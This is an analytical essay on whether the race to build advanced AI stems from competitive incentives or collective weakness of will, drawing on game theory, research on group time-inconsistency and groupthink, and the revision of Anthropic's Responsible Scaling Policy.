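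Peter Wood, whom she also cites, has a deeper objection. A country's citizens want different things, and a political process decides among them, so there may be no single ranking of outcomes to put in the table. Roussel and colleagues admit their model has this problem. The party in power in the United States is also playing a game against the other party, with a presidential election every four years, and what helps it win may harm the country in the long run.

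One response is to treat parties and ministries as the players instead of countries, though this quickly gets complicated. The objection applies at least as strongly to the weak-will explanation, because if a government has no overall ranking of the outcomes, it has no better judgment to act against. Companies are easier to model, because a board and a chief executive can decide the company's goals.

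Hernandez Flowerman's strongest support comes from the philosophers Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova, who she says argue that prisoner's dilemma models are too simplified to explain cooperation in the real world. One worry is that anyone can fill in the payoffs after the fact. If Alder races, we write 4 for racing alone, and if it slows down, we write 2.5. A table made that way would fit either choice, so it can't explain why Alder made the one it did.

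To do better, someone would have to estimate the payoffs independently. They could look at which contracts Alder lost when it launched late, how its investors reacted, and what it did when it knew a rival had slowed down. None of the models here does this. Fudenberg and Koh chose their numbers to illustrate their results, and even the 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model comes from researchers' opinions about risk, not from what states have gained or lost.

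So these models show only that incentives or mistrust could be the reason AI development continues. That is still enough to refute anyone who concludes from the race that somebody must be weak-willed.

### Talking a race into existence

Critics also argue that models of this kind can do harm by helping to create the situation they describe. Kopec, writing about climate change, thinks that when countries behave as the tragedy of the commons predicts, this may be partly because so many people have told them they are in one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has warned that talk of an AI race between the United States and China can help to bring one about.

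This could happen in the assurance game. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 70% chance that Birch will pace. Pacing is then worth 2.4 to Alder and racing 2.35, so Alder paces. If a few alarming articles lower its estimate to 60%, pacing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.3, so it races. Birch sees this and races too. The articles now look accurate, although both companies would have paced if nobody had written them.

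In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk wouldn't matter in this way, because Alder would race even if it trusted Birch completely. Someone who is sure that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma can therefore consistently dismiss the charge. But anyone less sure should be careful about calling it one, because if it is actually an assurance game, convincing people that it is a prisoner's dilemma could make them race.

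Talk can also change the payoffs. Politicians who describe a foreign company as an enemy may raise what Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity. In their model, when μ is 2 and two teams know each other's capability, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%.

People in the industry do talk this way. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence have pointed out that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to build superintelligence. Neither example shows that talk caused the race, because both companies already had serious competitors. But each side can truthfully cite the other as its reason to hurry, whether or not either wanted to race in the first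 place.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) offers some evidence from role-playing games in which people act as companies and governments. In most of the games, states ended up racing each other through their companies. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognized the problem early, built trust over years, and eventually signed treaties with strong verification. The paper also describes powerful actors as inevitably tempted to see AI as a race. But the players had heard for years that AI is a race and may have felt the same temptation, so it is hard to know whether the games show how governments would behave or only reflect what the players had been told.

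The charge also has a limit, because telling developers that there is no race helps only if it is true or if saying it makes it true. If Alder believes that Birch will pace but Birch races, Alder ends up with 1, its worst outcome. Birch's actual conduct and Alder's ability to observe it matter more than how anyone describes the situation.

### Most technologies are not races

Katja Grace, a researcher who has long argued against treating AI as an arms race, points out that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies it could. Most are not worth building, and people have held back even from some that are. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Fear of what a rival would do with such a vaccine did not lead any country to rush to finish one first.

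This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks people always build whatever they can. It is weaker evidence about AI, because strep A vaccines, like most technologies, didn't offer companies trillions of dollars or governments a military advantage.

Whether AI is a race depends mostly on how much better it is to come first than second. For many products the difference is small, because latecomers can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes. Dasdan mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose early 2025 models had reasoning abilities that suggested a lead in AI may not last. If leads are short, winning is worth less. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

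AI companies compete for customers, engineers and investment, as companies in other industries do. If Alder delays a model by three months, it may well lose some large contracts to Birch. That is a real incentive to hurry, but Alder could still be in business the next year. The more frightening models of the race rest on a much stronger assumption, that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else.

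## How far a divided group resembles a divided person

Humanity might behave like a weak-willed agent even though it is not an agent. The best support comes from the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, who showed that a group can abandon its plans the way an impulsive person does, even if none of its members is impulsive.

Economists call a person time-inconsistent if she reverses a plan as its date approaches without having learned anything new. The most familiar form is present bias, in which a person gives extra weight to immediate rewards. For example, a smoker might plan every Sunday to quit on Monday, then smoke on Monday.

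### Two steady directors and an unsteady board

Suppose Alder has two directors. They can release a model now, which is worth 10 to each of them, or a better-tested version next year, which is worth 14. Both directors are time-consistent, but one is more patient. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the share of a reward's value that remains after a year's wait. The patient director's discount factor is 0.9 and the impatient director's is 0.5. A reward two years away is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its full value to the patient director and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the impatient one.

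The board gives the directors equal weight by averaging their valuations. It therefore gives a weight of 1 to rewards now, 0.7 to rewards next year, and 0.53 to rewards the year after. It faces the same choice at two distances:

| | Release at the earlier date | Wait a year longer | Board prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for this year | 10 × 1 = 10 | 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 | Release |
| Planning for next year | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 14 × 0.53 = 7.42 | Wait |

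So the board releases this year's model immediately and plans to be more careful with the next one. But a year later it again compares 10 with 9.8 and drops the plan.

The patient director always wants to wait and the impatient one always wants to release, but the board reverses because the strength of their preferences changes. Waiting this year would leave the patient director 2.6 better off and the impatient one 3 worse off. In the plan for next year, waiting leaves the patient director 2.34 better off and the impatient one only 1.5 worse off, because she cares much less about anything a year away. She therefore objects less when the board makes the plan than when it has to carry it out.

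*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. If members differ in patience but otherwise value rewards alike, any group that adds up their utilities will be present-biased, whatever positive weights it gives them. The further ahead the group looks, the more its patient members dominate, because the others place little value on distant rewards. In a large population with discount factors spread evenly from 0 to 1, a reward loses half its value in the first year of delay and a third of the remainder in the second. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe impulsive individuals.

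### Why other formulas don't help

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers every formula that ranks plans for a group based on its members' preferences, including formulas that don't add up the members' utilities. Ideally, the formula would be time-consistent, rank one plan above another whenever every member prefers it (efficiency), and respond to more than one member's preferences (non-dictatorship). Jackson and Yariv prove that no formula can do all three if the members discount the future at different rates.

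An obvious idea is for the group to use the average discount factor every year. That would make it time-consistent, but it would sometimes overrule everybody. In an example adapted from Jackson and Yariv, one member cares only about the present, so her discount factor is 0. Another cares equally about every year, so his is 1. The group uses the average, 1/2, to compare three plans:

| Plan | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Value at 0 | Value at 1/2 | Value at 1 |
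|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Both members prefer the late plan to the level one, but the group's formula ranks the level plan higher.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third member joins with a discount factor of 1/2. The late plan now beats the level plan by two votes to one, the early plan beats the late one, and the level plan beats the early one. The same kind of cycle could arise among racers, pacers and stoppers, but this one comes entirely from differences in patience. The member with middling patience doesn't settle every vote the way a median voter does when options lie along a single line, because plans can differ in how they spread rewards over time as well as in how soon the rewards start.

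### What the theorem assumes

People clearly differ in patience. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) reports a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, where differences within countries accounted for 86.5% of the variation. The theorem also assumes that each member discounts at a constant rate and that plans cover more than two periods. Its basic form assumes that all members share one stream of rewards, though Jackson and Yariv extend it to cases where members receive different ones.

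The assumption of efficiency is a bigger problem when applying the theorem to the AI race. If Alder, Birch and Cedar would all rather slow down together, an efficient group would slow down, but in a prisoner's dilemma they race anyway. So the theorem describes a group that has already overcome its collective action problems and still can't stick to a plan. It can't explain why rival developers race, but it suggests what could go wrong if they, or their governments, set up a joint body to control the pace.

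The theorem also assumes that the group ranks plans the same way every year. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that without this assumption, a group can be time-consistent without a dictator if its members' weights change over time. Alder's directors start with half the weight each. To keep its plans, the board should give the patient director 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, of the weight in the next year. Waiting is then worth about 10.6, compared with 10 for releasing, so the board waits as planned.

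That may seem unfair to the impatient director, but Millner and Heal give an example in which fixed weights are less fair. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally between them. Ada spends most of her share over the next ten years while Bertha saves. If the planner then gave the twins' remaining years equal weight, she would transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already enjoyed her share. A planner who takes Ada's past spending into account will give her wishes less weight as time passes.

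Millner and Heal think fixed weights are more realistic when the decision keeps passing to new people. If a country finds a huge oil deposit, each generation will decide how much to extract based on how much it cares about its descendants, and won't feel bound by its grandparents' compromise. Decisions about AI fall somewhere in between. Most of the people affected next year are alive today, but nobody keeps a record of which of them have already had their way.

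Even when a group reverses its plans, "weak-willed" is an odd description. When Alder's board releases, it ranks releasing above waiting, so it isn't acting against its judgment at the time and isn't weak-willed in Davidson's sense. It looks more like Holton's dieter, who abandons his resolution at the party. But the dieter gives in to a desire he resolved to resist, whereas the board is listening to a director who wanted to release all along. Ignoring one of the directors would reliably stop the reversals, but few people would call that strength of will.

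### How groups choose in experiments

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose on behalf of a group. Sixty participants in Los Angeles acted as "social planners". Each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three, which affected only other people's earnings.

The experimenters used colored tokens to stand for rewards at different dates. A token for the present was worth one cent to everyone, while tokens for later dates were worth less, depending on the discount factor that the experimenters had assigned to each group member. In one pair of choices, member 1 had a discount factor of 0.2 and member 2 had 0.9. Member 3 got the same amount whatever the planner chose. The payments, in cents, were:

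| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who wants the highest total takes the 105 tokens when they are available now, but waits for 160 when both options are delayed by one period. More than a third of the participants did this. Across all choices of this kind, three quarters of the participants were present-biased and only one, less than 2%, was consistent. The rest were future-biased or showed a mixture of inconsistencies.

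Millner and Heal point out that no participant chose, waited, and then chose again, so the experiment couldn't show anyone reversing a plan. Most participants saw only the final payments, not the tokens, so they could look present-biased just by adding up three numbers. Participants in extra sessions who did see the tokens made much the same choices. The experiment does show that people who choose for a group usually take several members' interests into account, and that this is enough to produce the inconsistency.

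*Fickle groups* (Chaudhry and Hussain, 2024) reports a field experiment in Pakistan that did let time pass between choices. In it, 425 community health workers divided household visits between two days a week apart. They decided both individually and in random pairs, first a week before the first workday and again on the day itself. Individuals were already inconsistent, assigning about 9% fewer visits to the first day when it arrived than they had planned. When they decided in pairs, the shortfall grew to about 13%. The more present-biased partner had more influence on the pair's bias.

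Other groups have chosen more patiently than their members. In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) had 60 people in Rennes choose between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later, in three sessions four weeks apart. Participants were impatient and inconsistent when they chose alone, but patient and highly consistent in groups of five, which voted by majority after members told each other how they meant to vote. *Group collaboration reduces delay discounting of intertemporal choices and its duration* also reports that people became more patient after working together, although the effect on their individual choices was gone a week later.

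The Pakistani and French experiments differed in several ways, including the size of the groups and whether people made choices about work or money, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. But together they show that a group of people with different levels of patience won't necessarily behave like an impulsive person. Whether it does probably depends a lot on how the group makes decisions. Humanity has no procedure for making decisions about AI, so we can't learn much from these groups about how humanity will behave.

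### When voters undo their own precommitments

Real voters may well be present-biased themselves, as the health workers were. *Collective Self-Control* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) studies collective choice among such people. *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) models how an elected government can undermine its citizens' attempts at self-control.

In Bisin and colleagues' model, voters know that they will be tempted to overspend, so they put their savings into assets that they can't easily sell. When the temptation comes, they want the money anyway, and the government borrows on their behalf. People respond by locking away more of their savings, which increases the demand for public debt. Bisin and colleagues see this as a reason to put balanced-budget rules in a constitution, where the next majority can't easily change them. A law that slowed AI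 development would have the same weakness as the voters' savings plans if voters could repeal it as soon as an exciting new model was ready.

### A person as a series of selves

Some writers also reverse the comparison and treat a weak-willed person as a kind of group. The economist Thomas Schelling described a long-sighted and a short-sighted self, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie described a conflict between long-range and short-range interests. Gold explains in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control* how such a conflict can be a prisoner's dilemma.

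Gold asks us to imagine that a different self makes a smoker's decisions each day. Each self thinks a lifetime of not smoking would be better than a lifetime of smoking, but its first choice is to smoke today and have the later selves quit. Today's self gets all the pleasure of today's cigarette, while most of the benefit of abstaining goes to later selves. So today's self smokes, tomorrow's self reasons the same way, and the smoker never quits.

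As Gold says, the analogy isn't exact, because a person's selves act one after another and can remember what earlier selves did. She compares these selves to David Hume's two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the one who would have to help first expects nothing in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

If this is right, weak will is itself a collective action problem. "Humanity needs more self-control" would then mean only that people need to cooperate more, which anyone who blames the AI race on incentives already believes.

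Modeling a smoker as a series of daily selves doesn't easily remove the contrast between a divided group and a divided person either. If she were nothing more than those selves, today's self would be doing what it thinks best for itself. It wouldn't be acting against its own judgment, so the model would leave no room for weakness of will in Davidson's sense. Socrates similarly denied that people knowingly act against their own judgment.

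Gold thinks that a model like this has an impoverished idea of agency, because it leaves out the person who makes plans and carries them through. Her smoker can ask "What should I do now?" or ask what she should do as a person who lasts over time. To answer the second question, she works out the best plan for all her selves together and then does today's part of it. Gold calls this team reasoning. On her account, people give in to temptation when they see a choice only from the present, even though they know they have a future.

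There is some evidence for this. Gold cites studies by Daniel Bartels and his colleagues, who found that people who feel more connected to their future selves are more patient, and that strengthening this feeling increases patience. She admits that these people may just care more about their future selves, without thinking of them as a team.

Weak will differs from other collective action problems because the selves involved belong to one agent, not because their incentives are different. A smoker can make a judgment about her whole life and fail to act on it, but Alder, Birch and Cedar aren't parts of any agent that could do the same.

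Separate people can still reason as a team, and economists first developed the theory of team reasoning for this case. Typically, between 40% and 50% of people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas played once, anonymously and for money, though not necessarily because of team reasoning. Team reasoning may be the best argument for Ord's perspective of humanity, which encourages people to ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" But a sensible team member also considers whether the others are reasoning the same way.

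### What carries over from a person to a group

*Akrasia as a collective action problem*, a post on a rationalist forum, describes a woman named Maud, who sets her alarm for six but keeps hitting the snooze button. Morning Maud bears the whole burden of getting up, while the Mauds later in the day get the benefits. Maud can order herself to get up, reward herself with a good breakfast, or ask a friend to hold her to it. The post compares the order to government regulation and the reward to bargaining. Similarly to asking a friend, an AI company could ask an outside evaluator to hold it to its commitments.

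Rules also work for both people and groups. A company that decides about each launch separately can make exceptions as easily as a smoker who excuses each cigarette. According to Gold, the long-range interest in Ainslie's account has to act the same way every time. Gold's team can allow an occasional lapse if that is part of the best plan. Alder would face the same choice when writing a rule about safety tests. A strict rule will sometimes delay a harmless model, but if the rule allows exceptions, impatient managers can argue for them.

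Precommitment carries over less well from a person to a group. Ulysses was protecting a plan he fully agreed with from a change in his own desires. If Alder's board commits now to delaying next year's release, the patient director is protecting the plan from his colleague. She already wants to release next year's model on time and doesn't expect to change her mind. She might agree to the delay in exchange for getting her way on something sooner, but the board would then be making a deal between its members rather than resisting temptation.

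Ulysses also has only one body, so one set of ropes restrains all his later selves, whereas each rival developer needs a separate restraint.

A person's selves also share a fate. The woman who enjoys smoking is the same one who gets cancer, so even if she is fairly selfish, she has some reason to quit. AI developers, however, share a fate with bystanders only in the very worst catastrophes.

Groups have an advantage over a divided person because their members can punish one another. Tomorrow's self can't punish today's self for smoking, because today's self will be gone. Commenters on the post about Maud also doubted that she could punish one self without the others suffering for it. If she deprives herself of sleep for ignoring the alarm, all her selves are tired the next day. Developers exist at the same time, so Alder and Cedar can punish Birch for breaking an agreement.

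Rival developers need to know when one of them has broken an agreement. A smoker remembers whether she smoked yesterday, and she can sometimes quit just by deciding to, without anyone inspecting or forcing her. The developers may need inspectors, and perhaps a government that can impose penalties, to keep their agreement.

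## Governments and AI companies as weak-willed agents

Unlike humanity, a national government or a company has a procedure for making decisions, so it can reach a judgment of its own and then act against it. Hernandez Flowerman gives the most detailed account of how a government could do this. Her main example is the United States' failure to deal with climate change.

### Four ways for a government to fail

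Hernandez Flowerman adapts the philosopher Amélie Rorty's model of individual action to governments. A government has basic aims, which its constitution may spell out. It commits to achieving them, works out its options, judges which option is best, and acts. Its will can break down between any step and the next.

In a *failure of commitment*, a government has an aim but is too divided to commit to any way of pursuing it. It resembles a person who freezes because she has strong reasons for two incompatible plans. In the US, competition for control of Congress gives the parties reason to avoid cooperating on climate and to put off controversial votes until after the next election, so neither side's plan passes.

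In a *failure of rationality*, a government is committed to its aim but misjudges its options. Hernandez Flowerman thinks this can happen through adaptive preferences, which people form when they unconsciously play down what they can't have. Climate scientists had warned that keeping global warming below 1.5°C instead of 2°C would make an enormous difference. The US had the resources to do its part, but the Senate voted down the Green New Deal in 2019. Many later proposals were less ambitious, and some aimed only to keep warming below 2°C or 3°C.

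*True akrasia* occurs when a government judges that a policy would be best but doesn't form the intention to carry it out. Her examples involve veto points, where somebody can block a decision that most others support. The House and the Senate can each stop a climate bill. Every state has two senators regardless of population, so senators who represent a minority of Americans can defeat a policy most citizens want.

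Finally, a *failure to follow through* occurs when a government abandons a decision too readily. The Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, which took effect in November 2016. President Trump announced in 2017 that the US would leave, and President Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, after Hernandez Flowerman's paper appeared.

Only true akrasia fits Davidson's definition of weakness of will, which is acting against one's own better judgment, although failure to follow through is close to Holton's. A Congress that can't agree on a climate plan hasn't made a judgment that it could act against. Adaptive preferences change the judgment itself. A senator who votes for a 2°C plan may not have adapted her preferences, because she may still think 1.5°C is best and be settling for what she can get.

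### Whose judgment does a veto defeat?

It is hard to say what judgment the US government acts against when the Senate blocks a climate bill. Hernandez Flowerman treats majority agreement as the government's judgment, but she also argues that a government's will isn't just what most people want. She cites a 2019 survey in which most Americans said the government was doing too little about climate change, and denies that this amounted to political will.

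In Pettit's example, a company of three employees judged that it should give up a pay raise because its procedure led to that result, even though all three disagreed. By the same reasoning, the US government reaches a judgment about a bill through a procedure that involves the House, the Senate and the president. If the Senate rejects the bill, the government hasn't judged that it should become law, even though many people in the government have, because the constitution doesn't let them decide alone.

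Hernandez Flowerman concedes that democratic constitutions include such obstacles by design, and that they may stop a powerful country from acting rashly. A veto can therefore work like the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. A majority that opposes the veto may be giving in to temptation or may be right, and we can't tell which just from the fact that the veto exists. The comparison is imperfect because Ulysses chose to be tied up, while today's voters inherited their constitutional constraints.

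Aristotle's city is a much clearer case of a weak-willed government, because it has passed the right decrees but doesn't use them. A modern equivalent would be a legislature that orders an agency to inspect AI developers and then, without changing its mind, never gives it money to hire inspectors. No veto is stopping the legislature from acting on its judgment, since it has already passed the law.

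### Reversals after elections

The Paris reversals raise a different problem, because each president seems to have done what he thought best. Hernandez Flowerman argues that the United States remains the same agent when its personnel change, which fits the definition of a group agent, so Obama's government and Trump's were not two agents who disagreed. Because a single agent can also change its mind for good reasons, she adds that a revision is unreasonable if it keeps the agent from the course that best serves its basic aims. She also argues that failing to address climate change is not in America's interest.

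That may well be true, but then the charge of weak will depends on whether the abandoned policy was good. A government that dropped a harmful policy just as quickly would be reasonable by this standard. Similarly, May and Holton's respondents were more willing to call Phil weak-willed when he went out to pick fights than when he went to a movie. Anyone who already thinks a policy was bad will see its repeal as sensible.

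American policy on AI has reversed in much the same way. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Republican platform had promised the repeal because the party thought the order hindered innovation. The new administration was carrying out its own plan, so its decision looks much more like disagreement with Biden's policy than weakness of will.

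Trump could easily revoke the AI order and leave the Paris Agreement because neither had needed a vote in Congress. A law would have been harder both to pass and to repeal. So removing veto points would probably lead to fewer cases of what Hernandez Flowerman calls true akrasia, but more failures to follow through. A person who gains willpower usually gets better at both starting a diet and sticking to it, so this tradeoff is a reason to doubt that the two failures are forms of a single weakness.

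### Governments that mean what they sign

Some governments sign agreements they never believed in, which Urban and Swain (2023) treat as hypocrisy. Their Czech paper, *Když vlády jednají v rozporu s tím, k čemu se hlásí* ("When governments act contrary to what they profess"), focuses on governments that sincerely accept their climate commitments and break them anyway.

Urban and Swain think these governments are torn between two ways of being rational, rather than giving in to irrational desires. Concern for economic growth, profit and geopolitical competition overrides concern for the environment. For example, Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, told an energy conference in Texas that no country would find 173 billion barrels of oil and leave them in the ground. The audience gave him a standing ovation. Urban and Swain think he was accurately describing what counts as rational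 for a government in the economic system.

Urban and Swain's account plausibly describes a minister who worries about AI but subsidizes data centers because other countries do, though she may not be weak-willed. If she concluded that competition mattered more than safety, she followed her better judgment. She was weak-willed only if she concluded that safety mattered more and approved the subsidy anyway. Otherwise, the account is hard to distinguish from the incentive explanation.

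### Groupthink

The pressure to ignore one's own judgment can also come from colleagues. Szanto (2017), in *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink*, discusses a bank whose risk managers acknowledge dangers but jointly play them down to maximize profit. Each manager makes it easier for the others to do the same, and responsibility is spread so widely that nobody feels much of it.

Szanto's main example comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who observed a clinic's group of about 30 heavy smokers trying to quit. When one man said that he had stopped smoking, the others turned on him. Two of them insisted that the addiction was almost incurable, and the group soon agreed. Everyone applauded when the man eventually announced that he was back to two packs a day and wouldn't try to quit again until after the last meeting.

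Janis called this *groupthink*, in which people's desire to agree overrides their desire to assess the alternatives realistically. He thought it was most likely in close-knit groups that are under stress, are cut off from outside experts, and see little hope of finding a better plan than their leader's. Such groups consider few options, don't re-examine the risks of the one they prefer, and make no plans for what to do if it fails. Szanto adds that the group and its members influence each other. The group weakened the man's resolve, and his relapse then reassured the others that quitting was impossible.

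As Szanto admits, the smokers were not a group agent, because each wanted to quit for himself. The bank's risk unit is closer to an AI company. But groupthink often works by changing what people believe, and people who believe that a risk is small don't act against their judgment when they take it. Szanto has a separate term, *doxastic akrasia*, for believing something while accepting that the evidence against it is stronger. Cedar's managers would be doing this if they privately knew that the three trials they threw out were realistic.

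An AI company before a major launch may meet many of Janis's conditions, but close-knit groups can also make people more resolute. In another study that Szanto describes, Janis and a colleague found that smokers who had frequent contact with a partner came to dislike smoking more and had fewer symptoms of anxiety when they stopped. So much depends on which norms a company's staff enforce on each other.

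### What Anthropic promised

The best-documented test of these ideas in AI is Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models required. A footnote added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

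In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic also told the British government that it was adopting these rules unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable part. As late as May 2025, the summary at the start of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

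But the promise always had exceptions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, went much further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

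In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. But many of the stronger measures became recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

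| Situation | Policy from October 2024 | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't provide the safeguards a model needs | Pause or delay | No general promise to pause |
| A rival is about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic may go ahead, and must explain its reasoning in a report |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Pause or delay if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
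| All rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Pause or delay if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until its own safeguards are as good |

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if others didn't follow suit. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

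### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy. First, it was harder than expected to tell when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. For instance, the research institute RAND called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible" in a report and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

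In the policy itself, Anthropic mainly blames a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Anthropic admits this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision inside the company, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff had an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because they knew that doing so could trigger enormous costs. He thinks it is easier to assess risks honestly if an honest answer doesn't automatically stop the company's work. He also says he never thought unilateral commitments to pause were a good idea.

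### A lapse or a reasonable revision?

Anthropic doesn't seem weak-willed in Davidson's sense. Its leaders say that pausing alone would make things worse, so unless they secretly think otherwise, the company followed its own judgment. Holton's test is harder to pass, because an agent fails it by unreasonably dropping a resolution under the pressure that the resolution was supposed to withstand.

There is a good case that it did. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would face reckless competitors, and wrote that their conduct wouldn't excuse its own. It then dropped the promise largely because of competitors. It was also becoming clearer how much the company would have to give up to keep the promise. Karnofsky writes that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would require much stronger protection. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection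 in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much.

It also isn't obvious how much Anthropic had learned. One commenter on Karnofsky's post says it was clear from the start that incentives would push the company this way. If the worry was that a reckless rival would overtake it, the exception from 2024 already covered that. A critic could reasonably compare Anthropic to a dieter whose diet allows eating in an emergency, but who gives it up when tempted.

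However, Anthropic based its plan on the assumption that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. That assumption turned out to be false, but it was a reasonable hope in 2023, when Karnofsky thinks the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak. Holton excuses people who give up a resolution because they no longer believe its premise.

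The way Anthropic made the change is also evidence against a lapse. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and people who give in to temptation rarely take that long. Anthropic also published its reasons, kept costly safeguards it already had, and has continued to publish risk reports, most recently in August 2026.

Anthropic's three reasons don't support the change equally well. Unclear tests justify redrawing the danger thresholds, but not dropping the promise to pause once a model crosses them. The impossibility of the strictest security is a weaker reason than it looks, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't meet the standard, and it could still have done so. The case for the change therefore depends mostly on whether pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good. If Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed it would, and didn't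 talk themselves into that belief because they wanted to keep going, the change was a reasonable revision. The long public process makes this somewhat more likely than weak will, but the leaders could still have rationalized the change slowly and carefully.

### Promises, resolutions and the mast

Anthropic may also never have firmly resolved to pause. Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was not one of his main goals in designing such policies. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow.

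That wouldn't settle whether Anthropic treated people fairly. An agent makes a resolution to itself, but a promise gives other people a reason to rely on it, so someone who reasonably changes her plans can still wrong the people she promised. One commenter says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another says that people made career decisions because of the policy.

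Defenders of the change use the Ulysses comparison too. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the new policy as more flexible than tying the company to the mast, and an executive questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic's own model might cause a catastrophe, pausing would remove that particular danger, even though it wouldn't stop competitors. The company believes, however, that pausing would increase other dangers.

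### Bans on military work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report that grades developers on safety, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Max Tegmark's reaction was "Boy oh boy has that changed," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

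Competition is a weaker excuse for accepting military work than for failing to pause AI development. A developer can turn down a defense contract and still keep up with its rivals in building better models, although it loses some money and influence. A board that signed the contract while still judging military work to be wrong would be weak-willed in Davidson's sense. But the board could instead have decided that its country's armed forces needed good AI. We can't tell which happened from the fact that four companies moved in the same direction, since they may all have faced the same temptation or responded to the same arguments.

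### Evidence that would tell them apart

Records of a company's private discussions would help most. If Alder's board minutes record that the company ought to delay a model even if Birch doesn't, but the board approves its release on schedule, that is strong evidence of weak will. If the minutes record that a delay would only hand Birch the lead, Alder was responding to competition. Investigators should also look for Janis's warning signs, such as a board that never discussed a delay or consulted an outside expert, because nobody may have been willing to question the recorded reasons.

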